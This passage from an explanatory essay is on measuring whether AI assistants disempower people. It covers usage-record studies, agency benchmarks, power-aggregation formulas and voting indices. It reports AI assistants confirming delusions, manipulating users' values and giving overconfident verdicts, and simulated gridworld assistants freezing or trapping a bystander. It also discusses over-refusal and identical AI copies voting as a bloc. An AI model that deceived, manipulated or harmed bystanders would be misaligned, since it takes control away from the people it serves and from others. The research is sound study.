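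An AI version could keep the counting method and change the areas, perhaps to work, money, health care, dealings with the state and personal relationships. For each area, interviewers could ask who or what usually decides, whether the person has ever overruled an AI system, and what happened when she did. The last question matters most because it asks about an event that someone else can check.

### What records of AI use show

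Usage records avoid some of the problems of self-reports because they show what people did. The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* by the AI researcher Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. Each part of the definition corresponds to a kind of distortion that a conversation might cause.

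One AI model removed conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives these rates in its summary of the study:

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | About 1 in 1,300 |
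| Value judgment | The user routinely leaves questions of right and wrong to the assistant | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Personal topics carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. Users typically took an active part, asking for a verdict or a ready-made message and then accepting it, sometimes over dozens of exchanges about what to text a romantic interest.

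Potential disempowerment differs from actual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare these conversations to a visit to a doctor, whose expert authority and control over prescriptions create the potential to disempower patients. Whether a patient actually loses out depends on how the doctor uses that power. A transcript usually doesn't show what the user valued beforehand, what she did afterwards, or what she would have done without the assistant. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote, for example, may have found exactly the words she wanted.

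The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of actual distortion of reality in 0.048% of conversations, of action in 0.018%, and of value judgment in none. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

These rates are per conversation, and the study doesn't have the information needed to convert them into rates per person. Suppose a user has 1,000 conversations a year. If the severe reality cases, which occur in 1 in 1,300 conversations, were spread evenly, she would have about a 54% chance of at least one that year. If a small number of heavy users accounted for nearly all of them, almost everyone else's chance would be close to zero, even with the same overall rate.

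Estimated rates of rare events are also sensitive to classification errors. In tests against human labels, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level, but an error of one level can mean rating a moderate case as severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The results cover only one company's assistant, and other assistants could have quite different rates.

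The study examines whether people direct their influence towards ends of their own, which is what separates control from mere influence. Even perfect data of this kind would therefore not measure individual power. By the study's definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is situationally empowered, though he can attain very few goals, while someone who efficiently pursues values that a chatbot has pressed on her is disempowered, even if she attains many. A full picture of a person's influence needs evidence of both what they can attain and whether their goals are their own.

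### Why user ratings are a poor guide

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got more favourable ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

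People who leave ratings are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, this is good evidence that approval in the moment doesn't show that a person has kept control. The same caution applies to tests of assistants that are meant to increase people's control. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a coding assistant trained on a version of channel capacity. It fills in the parts that it predicts, with high confidence, any person would write, and leaves the more interesting decisions to the programmer. In a trial with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. This suggests that the assistant is useful, but a test of empowerment would have to check whether the programmers had more say over what their software ended up doing.

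### Testing the assistants instead of the users

Another approach is to test how AI assistants behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they expected to support human agency: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. They used 500 simulated requests for each behaviour, and another AI model scored the answers. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for not manipulating users' values.

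More capable models weren't consistently better. The latest models in the test asked far more clarifying questions than most older ones, but the scores of Anthropic's models on social boundaries fell from around 90% to between 12% and 24% within a generation. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but the worst at avoiding value manipulation. In the value manipulation tests, the user had an odd priority, such as a love of palindromes, and an assistant lost points for steering her towards money or some other conventional benefit.

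Newer models still have trouble in this area. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models in 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations. On measures of agency and purpose, the models showed the desired behaviour 56% of the time and avoided the undesired behaviour 44% of the time. For learning and skills, the figures were 46% and 16%.

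One of their conversations shows how a loss of agency can develop. A simulated user was deciding between a secure job with no prospects and a better one in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, first offered a framework for comparing the jobs and asked about money and reversibility. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and the model told the user to turn down the offer. When the user challenged this, the model admitted that it had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. A test of only the final answer would have missed the problem.

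This may not have been a failure. The user wanted a recommendation and was free to ignore it. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, and that some people would consider it appropriate for an AI built as a companion to agree to be one. An assistant that refuses too often can also reduce a person's influence by withholding help she has good reason to want.

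The scoring is also open to some doubt. When 19 outside experts reviewed a sample of ImpactBench conversations, the AI judge agreed with their majority verdict 83% of the time. But when asked whether the examples properly tested what they were meant to, the experts said yes in only 20 of 33 reviews.

These benchmarks are useful for comparing models and catching sudden changes in behaviour between versions. They don't measure anyone's influence, because the users are simulated and have no lives to control. To connect benchmark scores to influence, researchers would have to randomly assign real people to assistants that score high or low, and see which group could do more a few months later.

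### Telling an effective choice from a nominal one

A nominal choice is one that a person makes without its giving her any real say. Whatever the source of evidence, these questions help to identify one:

1. Would the outcome have been different if she had chosen differently? This is Barry's idea of decisiveness. The most direct test is to have people pick the other option in a sample of cases and see whether anything changes.
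2. Do the options differ in ways that matter to her, and who drew them up? A choice among three plans means little if an AI system has already dropped the only one she would have wanted.
3. How often does she get what she picks?
4. Does she know what she is choosing? If she writes down what she expects to happen, someone can compare it with what does happen.
5. Does she have the time and skill to compare the options? Someone who approves 60 plans an hour has one minute for each.
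6. Can she refuse without losing something she can't do without, such as her job?
7. Can she change her mind once the AI system has started work? *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the point that a person can keep the final decision over whether to use what an AI system produced and still lack control over the action it carries out.
8. What could she do without the assistant? *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends comparing people with and without AI support, and checking whether repeated use leaves them more or less able to act alone.
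9. Does she still stand by the choice once she knows how it turned out?

A single failure can make a choice nominal, so it would be a mistake to add up the answers and set a pass mark of 80%. One of the ten remaining dispatchers at the delivery firm might know the city well, understand every plan she reads and have nothing to fear from objecting. But if the vans leave before she opens the plan, her approval has no effect on where they go.

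## Combining individual measures into one figure

Once a study has given everyone affected by an AI system an influence score, the scores can be combined into one number to show whether influence went up or down overall. This means deciding how far one person's gain makes up for another person's loss.

Suppose two people each have 3 bits of power, so each can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes. A change then raises one person to 6 bits and lowers the other to 2. This is an improvement by the sum, which rises from 6 to 8, and by the average, which rises from 3 to 4, but it is a loss by the minimum, which falls from 3 to 2.

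Sums and averages count every bit equally, no matter who has it, so they can rise when someone concentrates power. Suppose 100 people have 3 bits each. One of them seizes control and now makes 400 independent yes-or-no decisions, which is 400 bits, while the other 99 have no choices left. The average rises from 3 to 4. The minimum would fall to zero, as it should, but it depends only on the person with the least influence, so one patient in a coma would keep a whole country's figure at zero whatever happened to everyone else.

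### Giving more weight to people with little power

Heitzig and Potham propose a compromise between the average and the minimum:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here $I_h$ is person $h$'s individual power in bits, which reflects how many goals she could attain, and $\xi$ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much priority people with little power get. The sum can be read as a tally of disempowerment. With $\xi = 1$, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the tally, a person with 1 bit a half, and a person with 3 bits an eighth. The logarithm converts the tally into bits, and the minus sign makes $P$ higher when the tally is smaller.

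Two people with 3 bits each have a tally of $1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4$, so $P = 2$. If one rises to 6 bits and the other falls to 2, the tally becomes $1/64 + 1/4$ and $P$ falls to about 1.91, even though the sum of their bits rises from 6 to 8. The second person's loss of one bit adds $1/8$ to the tally, while the first person, however many bits she gains, can remove at most the $1/8$ she originally contributed.

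Heitzig and Potham didn't simply pick this formula. They listed requirements for a reasonable total and proved that only formulas of this form meet them all. The main requirements are:

- *Individualism:* the total depends only on people's individual scores.
- *Anonymity:* it doesn't matter who has which score. If a minister and a cleaner swapped scores, the total would stay the same.
- *Independence:* if someone has the same score under two policies, that score has no effect on which policy comes out ahead.
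- *Disempowerment focus:* adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged.
- *Inequality aversion:* moving some bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as the first person doesn't end up with less than the second.

They also require the total to rise whenever anyone's score rises, which rules out using the lowest score as the total. And if every goal takes everyone longer to reach, so that all their chances shrink by the same factor, they require the ranking of any two situations to stay the same.

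In outline, the proof starts from anonymity and independence, which mean that we must convert each score with the same function and then add up the results. A common delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's score, and only three kinds of function keep all rankings intact when that happens. One is a straight line, which amounts to adding up bits. Another is a growing exponential, which favours the powerful. The last is $-2^{-\xi I}$, which rises towards zero and levels off. Inequality aversion excludes the first two. The outer logarithm comes from a further requirement that one person's power over two unrelated parts of life should add up.

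Disempowerment focus would have excluded the same two functions, since neither levels off, so it is the requirement to question. Someone who thinks an all-powerful newcomer makes humanity more powerful, since the newcomer is human too, should reject the requirement and may prefer a different total. But the requirement seems right for detecting whether people are losing power, because it prevents one person's supremacy from hiding everyone else's losses.

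The exact formula is harder to defend than its general shape. Without the requirement about delays, many other functions that level off would also work, such as $-1/(1+I)$. The proof also doesn't determine $\xi$, which can change the ranking. With $\xi = 0.5$, the pair with 6 and 2 bits gets 0.68 and the equal pair only 0.50, so the unequal pair ranks higher. The ranking reverses at about $\xi = 0.88$. Values near zero give nearly the same rankings as the average, and very large values give nearly the same rankings as the minimum. Anyone who publishes $P$ should therefore show the result for several values of $\xi$.

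### Populations of different sizes

Adding a third person with 3 bits to the equal pair lowers $P$ from 2 to about 1.42. If all eight billion people had 3 bits each, $P$ would be about −29.9. Heitzig and Potham accept negative values and suggest reading them as amounts of disempowerment, but that doesn't help with comparing a small country to a large one.

A simple correction is to add $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of people, and divide the result by $\xi$. This gives the number of bits each person would need to produce the same tally if everyone had an equal number. The table uses $\xi = 1$.

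| Individual power (bits) | Sum | Average | Minimum | $P$ | Corrected $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6, 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1.91 | 2.91 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1.42 | 3 |
| 3, 3, unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3 | 2 | 3.58 |

In the last row, adding an all-powerful person leaves $P$ at 2 but raises the corrected figure from 3 to 3.58, so the corrected figure no longer satisfies disempowerment focus. The uncorrected figure is better for following a fixed group of people, and the corrected one is better for comparing groups of different sizes.

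The order of the calculation also matters. Heitzig and Potham combine people at each moment, then combine the moments. Suppose Ana has 6 bits this year and 2 next year, and Ben has 2 this year and 6 next year. $P$ is 1.91 in both years. It is also 1.91 in both years if Ana always has 6 bits and Ben always has 2, so the yearly values of $P$ don't show whether people take turns or one person always has more power. If we average each person's power over the two years first, Ana and Ben have 4 bits each when they take turns, and $P$ is 3, but it is still 1.91 when Ana always has more. Heitzig and Potham mention calculating lifetime power first as an alternative, but prefer their own order partly because it gives a figure for the present, which they can use to compare generations.

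### Whether others' gains can make up for a last choice

One consequence of the formula looks like a protection of basic rights. Suppose one person drops from 1 bit to 0, losing her last choice between two outcomes, while $k$ other people who also had 1 bit gain power. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to the others, however large, can make up for her loss if

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

Before the change, the $k+1$ people each add $2^{-\xi}$ to the tally. Afterwards, the person with no choices adds 1 by herself. The tally can therefore fall only if $(k+1) \times 2^{-\xi}$ was more than 1.

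With $\xi = 1$, the limit is one other person, which is why Heitzig and Potham chose that value in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of their theory. They connect it to the idea of minimal individual rights, and in the later paper they acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme.

An invented hospital case shows how strict the rule is. Three paralysed patients each have a device that lets them answer yes or no, which is their only way to influence anything. The hospital could dismantle one device and use the parts to give another patient a full keyboard. With $\xi = 1$ the formula rules this out, however much the other patient would gain, and most people would probably agree with that result.

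But suppose the parts could improve both remaining devices, so that those two patients could choose among five answers instead of two. The tally would fall from 1.5 to 1.4, which counts as an improvement under the formula, even though the first patient could no longer communicate at all. Any right the formula gives that patient is weak, because three more options for each of two other people are enough to override it. To protect one person against gains to everyone else in the world, $\xi$ would have to be about 33, and the total would then behave almost exactly like the minimum.

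The protection also covers people who are far from losing their last choice. With $\xi = 1$, if two people can each choose among 1,024 options and one of them loses half, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the argument from minimal rights no longer applies, because someone with 512 options left still has plenty of choice.

Smaller losses are easier to offset. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if someone with many options loses one, it is enough to give two more to an equally powerful person, or five more to someone with twice as many options.

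So the rule is too strict about large losses for people who have a lot of power, and too lenient when a few people gain at the expense of someone who has almost none. Raising or lowering $\xi$ can't fix both problems. A separate minimum level of power would work better, with the number of people below it published alongside $P$.

### Cohen's locked room

All these totals start from a separate score for each person. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a problem case for such totals in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to get out, but doing so will trap the other nine for good. Nobody tries to leave.

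Each of the ten is free to leave, but only as long as the others stay. Cohen called this *collective unfreedom*, and thought that workers under capitalism were in a similar position. Any one worker might start a business and leave the working class, but they couldn't all do it. The 190 dispatchers who lost their jobs at the delivery firm could face the same problem. If a rival firm has five vacancies, a careers adviser can truthfully tell each dispatcher that they could get a job there if few of the others apply.

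Unlike in Cohen's room, all ten people in an open room can leave one after another. If we hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, each person has 1 bit in either room, since she can be inside or outside. The sum is 10 bits and $P$ is about −2.3 for both rooms. But the people in Cohen's room can bring about only 11 results (nobody leaves, or one of the ten does), while those in the open room can bring about 1,024.

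Heitzig and Potham's individual measure does better than this because it averages over the goals that other people might have. Suppose each of the others in Cohen's room has a 50% chance of wanting to leave, and luck decides who gets to the key first. Someone who wants to leave then has only about a 20% chance of getting out, and her power is about 0.06 bits instead of 1.

Even so, the separate scores don't reflect what people could achieve by agreeing on a plan. Imagine another room, where the door has an independent 80% chance of jamming for each person. Everyone has a 20% chance of getting out, so the scores and any total calculated from them are the same as in Cohen's room. But in Cohen's room the ten could agree on who should leave, and that person would certainly get out, while in the room with the faulty door no agreement would improve anyone's chances. The union in the example of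 the two towns was likewise missing from any total of separate scores.

Andreas Schmidt argues in *Does collective unfreedom matter?* that Cohen's case reveals a mistake in how we score each person's freedom and gives us no reason to stop adding up the scores. On the republican view of freedom, developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person is less free if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her, whether or not they use it. Each person in Cohen's room could lock up the other nine for life. All ten are therefore less free than they would be in the open room, so the total is lower too.

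Schmidt counts only the freedom of individuals, for two main reasons. The first is that freedom is valuable because of what it does for individual people. The second is that anyone who also counts the freedom of groups has to say which groups, since everyone belongs to a great many, including the group of people who share their surname.

He also considers two other ways to keep using individual scores. We could count a freedom only if everyone can use it at once, but the political philosopher John Gray pointed out that a telephone network would then make its customers unfree, because it can't carry all their calls at once. The philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that the freedom to leave is more valuable when leaving doesn't trap anyone else, so each prisoner in Cohen's room has a less valuable freedom.

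Schmidt replies to Kramer by changing the case. Nine of the ten are now criminals, and if they get trapped they will serve only the sentences they deserve. The tenth is innocent but would be locked up for life, and she has to wait two hours before she may leave. She would do nothing wrong by leaving, so Kramer's explanation doesn't apply. But for those two hours, her whole future depends on what the other nine decide.

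This is a good answer to Cohen's original case, but it makes measurement harder. To score one person, a researcher has to look at her options and also find out who could take them away. The answer also doesn't cover every kind of collective unfreedom. Schmidt acknowledges that a worker who leaves the working class doesn't usually trap the others, so he explains workers' lack of freedom in other ways, such as their employers' power over them. A dispatcher who takes one of the five vacancies doesn't dominate anyone either, because the problem is a shortage of jobs.

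A simple precaution is to calculate each score twice, first assuming that other people behave as they do now and then assuming that they all try to use the same option. A dispatcher who applies alone is sure of a job, but if all 190 apply, her chance is under 3%. A large drop means that one person's freedom depends on others not using theirs. It isn't evidence that anything is wrong, since the scores of Gray's telephone customers would drop sharply too.

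### When helping one person harms another

The people in Cohen's room can take away one another's options, and an AI assistant can do the same on its user's behalf, even if the user never asked for it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a collection of simple simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each world is a grid, five squares by five in the main experiments, with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, an assistant and a bystander. The user and the bystander each head for a target square, earn a point on reaching it, and then get a new target at random.

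The researchers compared three objectives for the assistant. The first was to maximise the user's empowerment, which they measured by how much the user's actions affect where the user is three steps later. The second was to infer the user's target and help the user reach it. The third, which they tried only in a smaller follow-up, was to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

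They also varied what the assistant could do, and generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities:

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when the assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

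None of these assistants had any reason to harm the bystander, whose empowerment played no part in their training. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the target for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user never needed to go to that corner. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

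The layouts were the same for both objectives, so crowded grids alone can't explain the results. The difference between objectives could easily be chance for the two less capable assistants, but it was far too large to be chance for the two more capable ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes it to stop them. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment already assumes the bystander will move at random, so it has less to gain from freezing it.

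The choice of baseline may also be part of the explanation. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the bystander's baseline empowerment and makes a trained assistant that rarely freezes anyone look better. The percentages also depend on the layouts. The researchers' program boxed in the user at the start and tried to keep the bystander's path clear, so the user had a lot to gain from help and the bystander had a lot to lose. The experiments are good evidence that helping one person can accidentally disempower another, but they don't show how often this happens outside a grid.

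In the follow-up, the researchers used 110 layouts in which agents had to pick up a key before they could score. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Switching to the sum of both agents' empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106, by a fairly large amount on average, and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more points and the user earned fewer. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the researchers don't give the average size of the user's loss.

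Adding the two scores with equal weight also fails to protect the bystander. If an assistant that maximised the sum could raise the user from 2 bits to 4 by lowering the bystander from 2 bits to 1, it would do so, because the sum would rise from 4 to 5. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ would fall from 1 to 0.83, so an assistant that maximised $P$ would not make this change.

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot on their objective. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a human could get through, without knowing where the human wanted to go. But the grid contained only one human. With one person and $\xi = 1$, $P$ is that person's individual power, so the experiment couldn't test how the robot would treat a bystander.

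## Telling the amount of influence from its distribution

People can lose influence without anyone else gaining it, and they can have equal influence because none of them has any. To tell such cases apart, we need two figures, one for how much influence people have and one for how it is divided among them. The difference is clearest in voting, where the rules determine the result of each combination of votes, so we can calculate influence exactly.

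### How often one vote decides

The number of votes someone has is a poor guide to their influence. Suppose three shareholders have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. Each of the two smaller shareholders can change the result only when the largest votes yes and the other smaller one votes no. So the two have the same influence, even though one has 49 times as many votes.

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, credit the first scientific measure of voting power to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, who published it in 1946. Political scientists mostly overlooked it. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s, and it usually goes by his name. The *Banzhaf measure* is the chance that one person's vote decides the outcome when each of the others votes yes or no at random, as if tossing a fair coin. With $n$ voters,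 the others can vote in $2^{n-1}$ ways, so

$$\text{influence of voter } i = \frac{\text{number of those ways in which } i\text{'s vote decides}}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member's vote is decisive when the other two disagree. They disagree in two of the four ways they can vote, so her influence is 1/2. If the committee has to be unanimous, her vote is decisive only when both of the others vote yes, so her influence is 1/4. The table also includes a committee with a dictator, and one whose votes have no effect because a machine makes every decision.

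| Rule | Members' individual influence | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Unanimity | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Dictator | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Machine decides alone | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

This is Barry's decisiveness applied to voting. Under majority rule, a proposal passes 75% of the time if a given member votes for it and 25% of the time if she votes against it, a difference of 1/2. When the machine decides, some of the proposals she likes will still pass by luck.

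Switching from majority to unanimity halves everyone's influence, and nobody gains what the members lose. The committee has simply become harder to move. The sociologist James Coleman had a measure for this, the *power of a collectivity to act*, which is the share of all possible combinations of votes that pass a proposal:

$$A = \frac{\text{combinations that pass the proposal}}{2^{\,n}}$$

The share of vote combinations that pass a motion is 4/8 for a three-member committee that decides by majority and 1/8 for one that requires unanimity. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) found that the UN Security Council's rules had left it almost unable to act from the start, and that enlarging it reduced its power to act further. If we count abstentions as votes against, 57 of 2,048 combinations (2.8%) would have passed a resolution in the original council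 of eleven, and 848 of 32,768 (2.6%) would pass one in the present council of fifteen.

The power to act is a property of the organisation and doesn't depend on who inside it decides. The committee with a dictator also scores 1/2, as would a firm in which a machine approved half of all proposals and no person had any say.

Coleman also split each member's influence into a power to initiate action and a power to prevent it. *Voting Power* (2012) explains that the first is the chance that a member could turn a defeat into a win, and the second is the chance that she could turn a win into a defeat. In the unanimous committee, seven combinations fail and she can turn only one of them into a win, so her power to initiate is 1/7. But her power to prevent is 1, because the only winning combination includes her vote and would fail without it. Her Banzhaf figure of 1/4 doesn't show this difference.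 Someone who mainly wants people to be able to stop an AI system from acting might reasonably choose unanimity, even though it halves the Banzhaf figures.

### Why a share can't show a loss

The best-known alternative to the Banzhaf measure is the index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. In their model, members declare their support for a proposal one after another, in random order. The *pivotal* member is the one whose support first gives the proposal enough votes to pass. A member's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the proportion of possible orders in which she is pivotal.

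Three members can line up in six orders. The second in line is always pivotal under majority rule, and the third is always pivotal under unanimity. Each member comes second in two orders and third in two, so each is pivotal in a third of the orders and scores 1/3 under either rule.

Each order has exactly one pivotal member, so the scores always add up to 1. The index therefore can't show a fall in the total, such as the one from 1.5 to 0.75 in the table. If the machine counts as a fourth voter, it scores 1 and the people score 0, so the index can show influence passing from people to a machine. But if a fixed rule rejected every proposal, nobody would be pivotal and the index would be undefined.

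Felsenthal and Machover trace the problem to what Shapley and Shubik set out to measure. They distinguish *P-power*, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves, from *I-power*, a voter's influence over the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik index measures P-power, which makes sense when parties are dividing up ministries, but most decisions don't involve a fixed prize for the winners to share. A vote to clean up a river, for example, also benefits the people who voted against it.

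To compare bodies of different sizes, researchers often rescale the Banzhaf measure so that everyone's figures add up to 1, but it then loses its advantage. *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (2014) points out that rescaling destroys information because the scaling factor depends on the voting rule. After rescaling, members of both the majority committee and the unanimous committee again get 1/3 each.

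The human share of influence has the same limitation. If an all-human committee switches from majority rule to unanimity, the human share stays at 100% while each member loses half her influence.

### What voters could do together

Adding up the raw figures can also mislead. In a majority vote of 1,000,001 people, one vote is decisive only when the other million split exactly in half. If everyone votes at random, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,253. Adding up this chance for all the voters gives about 798, although they are deciding only one question and complete control of it would count as 1.

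For a large number of voters $n$, each person's influence under majority rule is roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so the sum is roughly $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. If the electorate quadruples, each person's influence halves but the sum doubles. A rising sum may therefore mean only that more people have joined.

Joint influence avoids this problem. Biswas and Sarkar (2021), in *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function*, compare four ways to define it, the oldest of which comes from the computer scientists Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial. For a group $T$, it is

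$$J(T) = P(\text{the votes of everyone outside } T \text{ leave the outcome open})$$

when everyone outside $T$ votes at random. If $T$ contains one person, this is the Banzhaf measure. If $T$ contains all 1,000,001 voters, nobody is outside it, so $J(T) = 1$. In the committee of three, the members' joint influence is 1 under majority, unanimity or a dictator, and zero when the machine decides alone.

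Joint influence can also be much larger than the sum of individual influences. If 21 people must be unanimous, each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, and these chances sum to about 0.00002. Yet their joint influence is 1, because together they can pass or block anything.

Biswas and Sarkar criticise this definition because it can give a group more influence than the sum of its members' influence. That seems to be an advantage in a measure of human power, because it captures the strength of a union, which its members' separate scores leave out.

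Their other criticism, that the measure is coarse, is more persuasive. It gives the majority committee and the unanimous committee the same score, although the second rejects almost everything unless its members coordinate. Their own measure is twice the chance that the result would change if everyone in the group voted again at random. By that measure the majority committee scores 1 and the unanimous one about 0.44. The unanimous committee scores lower because its result responds less to members who vote separately. $J(T)$ instead measures what the members could do if they agreed.

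### Replacing voters with AI systems

Suppose AI systems take over seats on the majority committee one by one, and each votes at random, independently of the others. With one AI among the three members, the two people still have a joint influence of 1, since they win whenever they agree. With two AIs, the remaining person decides only when the AIs disagree, so human joint influence is 1/2, and with three AIs it is zero.

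The sum of the people's individual influences falls in equal steps, from 1.5 to 1, then 0.5, then zero. The first replacement doesn't reduce their joint influence, even though one person loses her seat and all her influence.

In a larger body, joint influence can stay high through most of the replacements and then collapse. The next table shows two versions of an invented council of 101 members that decides by majority. The AI systems vote independently in the first version, while in the second they are copies of one model that always vote alike.

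| AI seats | Human joint influence, independent AIs | Human joint influence, identical AIs | One person's influence, identical AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | Almost 0 |
| 51 | Almost 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose AI systems replace people one at a time in a body with 101 seats. As long as people hold 51 seats, they can outvote the AIs, however the AIs vote. If the AIs are identical, the 51st replacement takes people's joint influence from 1 to 0, although it might look just like the fifty before it. If the AIs vote independently, their votes largely cancel out, so 21 people who vote together could still decide the result 98% of the time.

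When the AIs are identical, a fall in each person's influence gives an early warning. Twenty copies cut that influence by about nine-tenths, because a bloc of twenty usually decides the vote unless the people lean heavily the other way. Independent AIs produce no such warning, because each remaining person's influence stays at 0.08 until she too is replaced. Anyone monitoring a real council would therefore need to count the seats that AI systems hold and test how often those systems vote alike.

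Two groups can both have a joint influence close to 1. In votes among 20 identical AIs and 81 people, the AIs would decide 97% of the outcomes if the people voted at random, and the people would decide all of them if they voted together. Joint influence describes what a group could do if it alone were coordinated, so the figures for people and AI systems can add up to more than 1.

A small coordinated group can decide a large vote. In a majority vote of about a million people, 2,000 who voted together would decide the result about 95% of the time if everyone else voted at random. Computer scientists study the same problem as collective coin-flipping, in which a group of players tries to produce a fair random result even though some of them cheat. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park explain in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* that majority voting can tolerate a number of cheating players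 proportional to the square root of the total number of players. Ben-Or and Linial proposed significantly more robust schemes in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values* (1985).

But better rules can reduce a group's influence only so far. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) proves that in any one-round scheme with $n$ participants and two possible results, some group of at most about $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ participants can force one of the results almost every time. The group chooses its votes after the others have chosen theirs at random. As $n$ grows, the fraction of participants needed shrinks towards zero. The theorem holds even if participants can send long messages rather than just yes or no votes.

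This matters for AI because copies of one model may vote alike without ever communicating, while people usually have to organise. But the theorem doesn't give a usable number for a real electorate. Going from a million voters to a trillion makes $\sqrt{\log n}$ only 1.4 times as large, so the fraction shrinks very slowly. The group may also be able to force only one of the two results, which might not be the one it wants.

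### Equal because nobody has any

Members have equal influence in three of the four committees in the first table, including the one where the machine decides. If the dictator handed all decisions to the machine, influence among the members would become more equal because the dictator, like the other members, would have none.

In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1990) describes this problem while summarising his earlier article *What Is Equality? Part 4*. He compares political power horizontally, between private citizens, and vertically, between citizens and officials. Horizontal equality alone is compatible with tyranny, since the citizens of a totalitarian dictatorship are equal in having no political power.

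Treating the machine as an official would reveal the problem in the last committee, since the machine has an influence of 1 and each member has zero. But a vertical comparison needs someone at the top. The 21 people who have to be unanimous are equal and nobody ranks above them, so only the amounts show that each has almost no influence alone.

Vertical equality seems impossible in a representative democracy, since no voter has as much power to make decisions as a president. Dworkin therefore distinguishes *impact*, the difference someone makes by her own vote or choice, from *influence*, which also includes the difference she makes by persuading others. This sense of influence is narrower than the general one. A senator who always votes as most constituents want has far more impact than they do, but her own preferences carry no more weight than any of theirs, so in that sense they all have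 roughly equal influence.

The Banzhaf measure captures impact. If a government censors one citizen and lets another run a newspaper, each still has one vote and the same Banzhaf score. A study of AI's effect on elections would therefore also need to measure who can reach and persuade voters.

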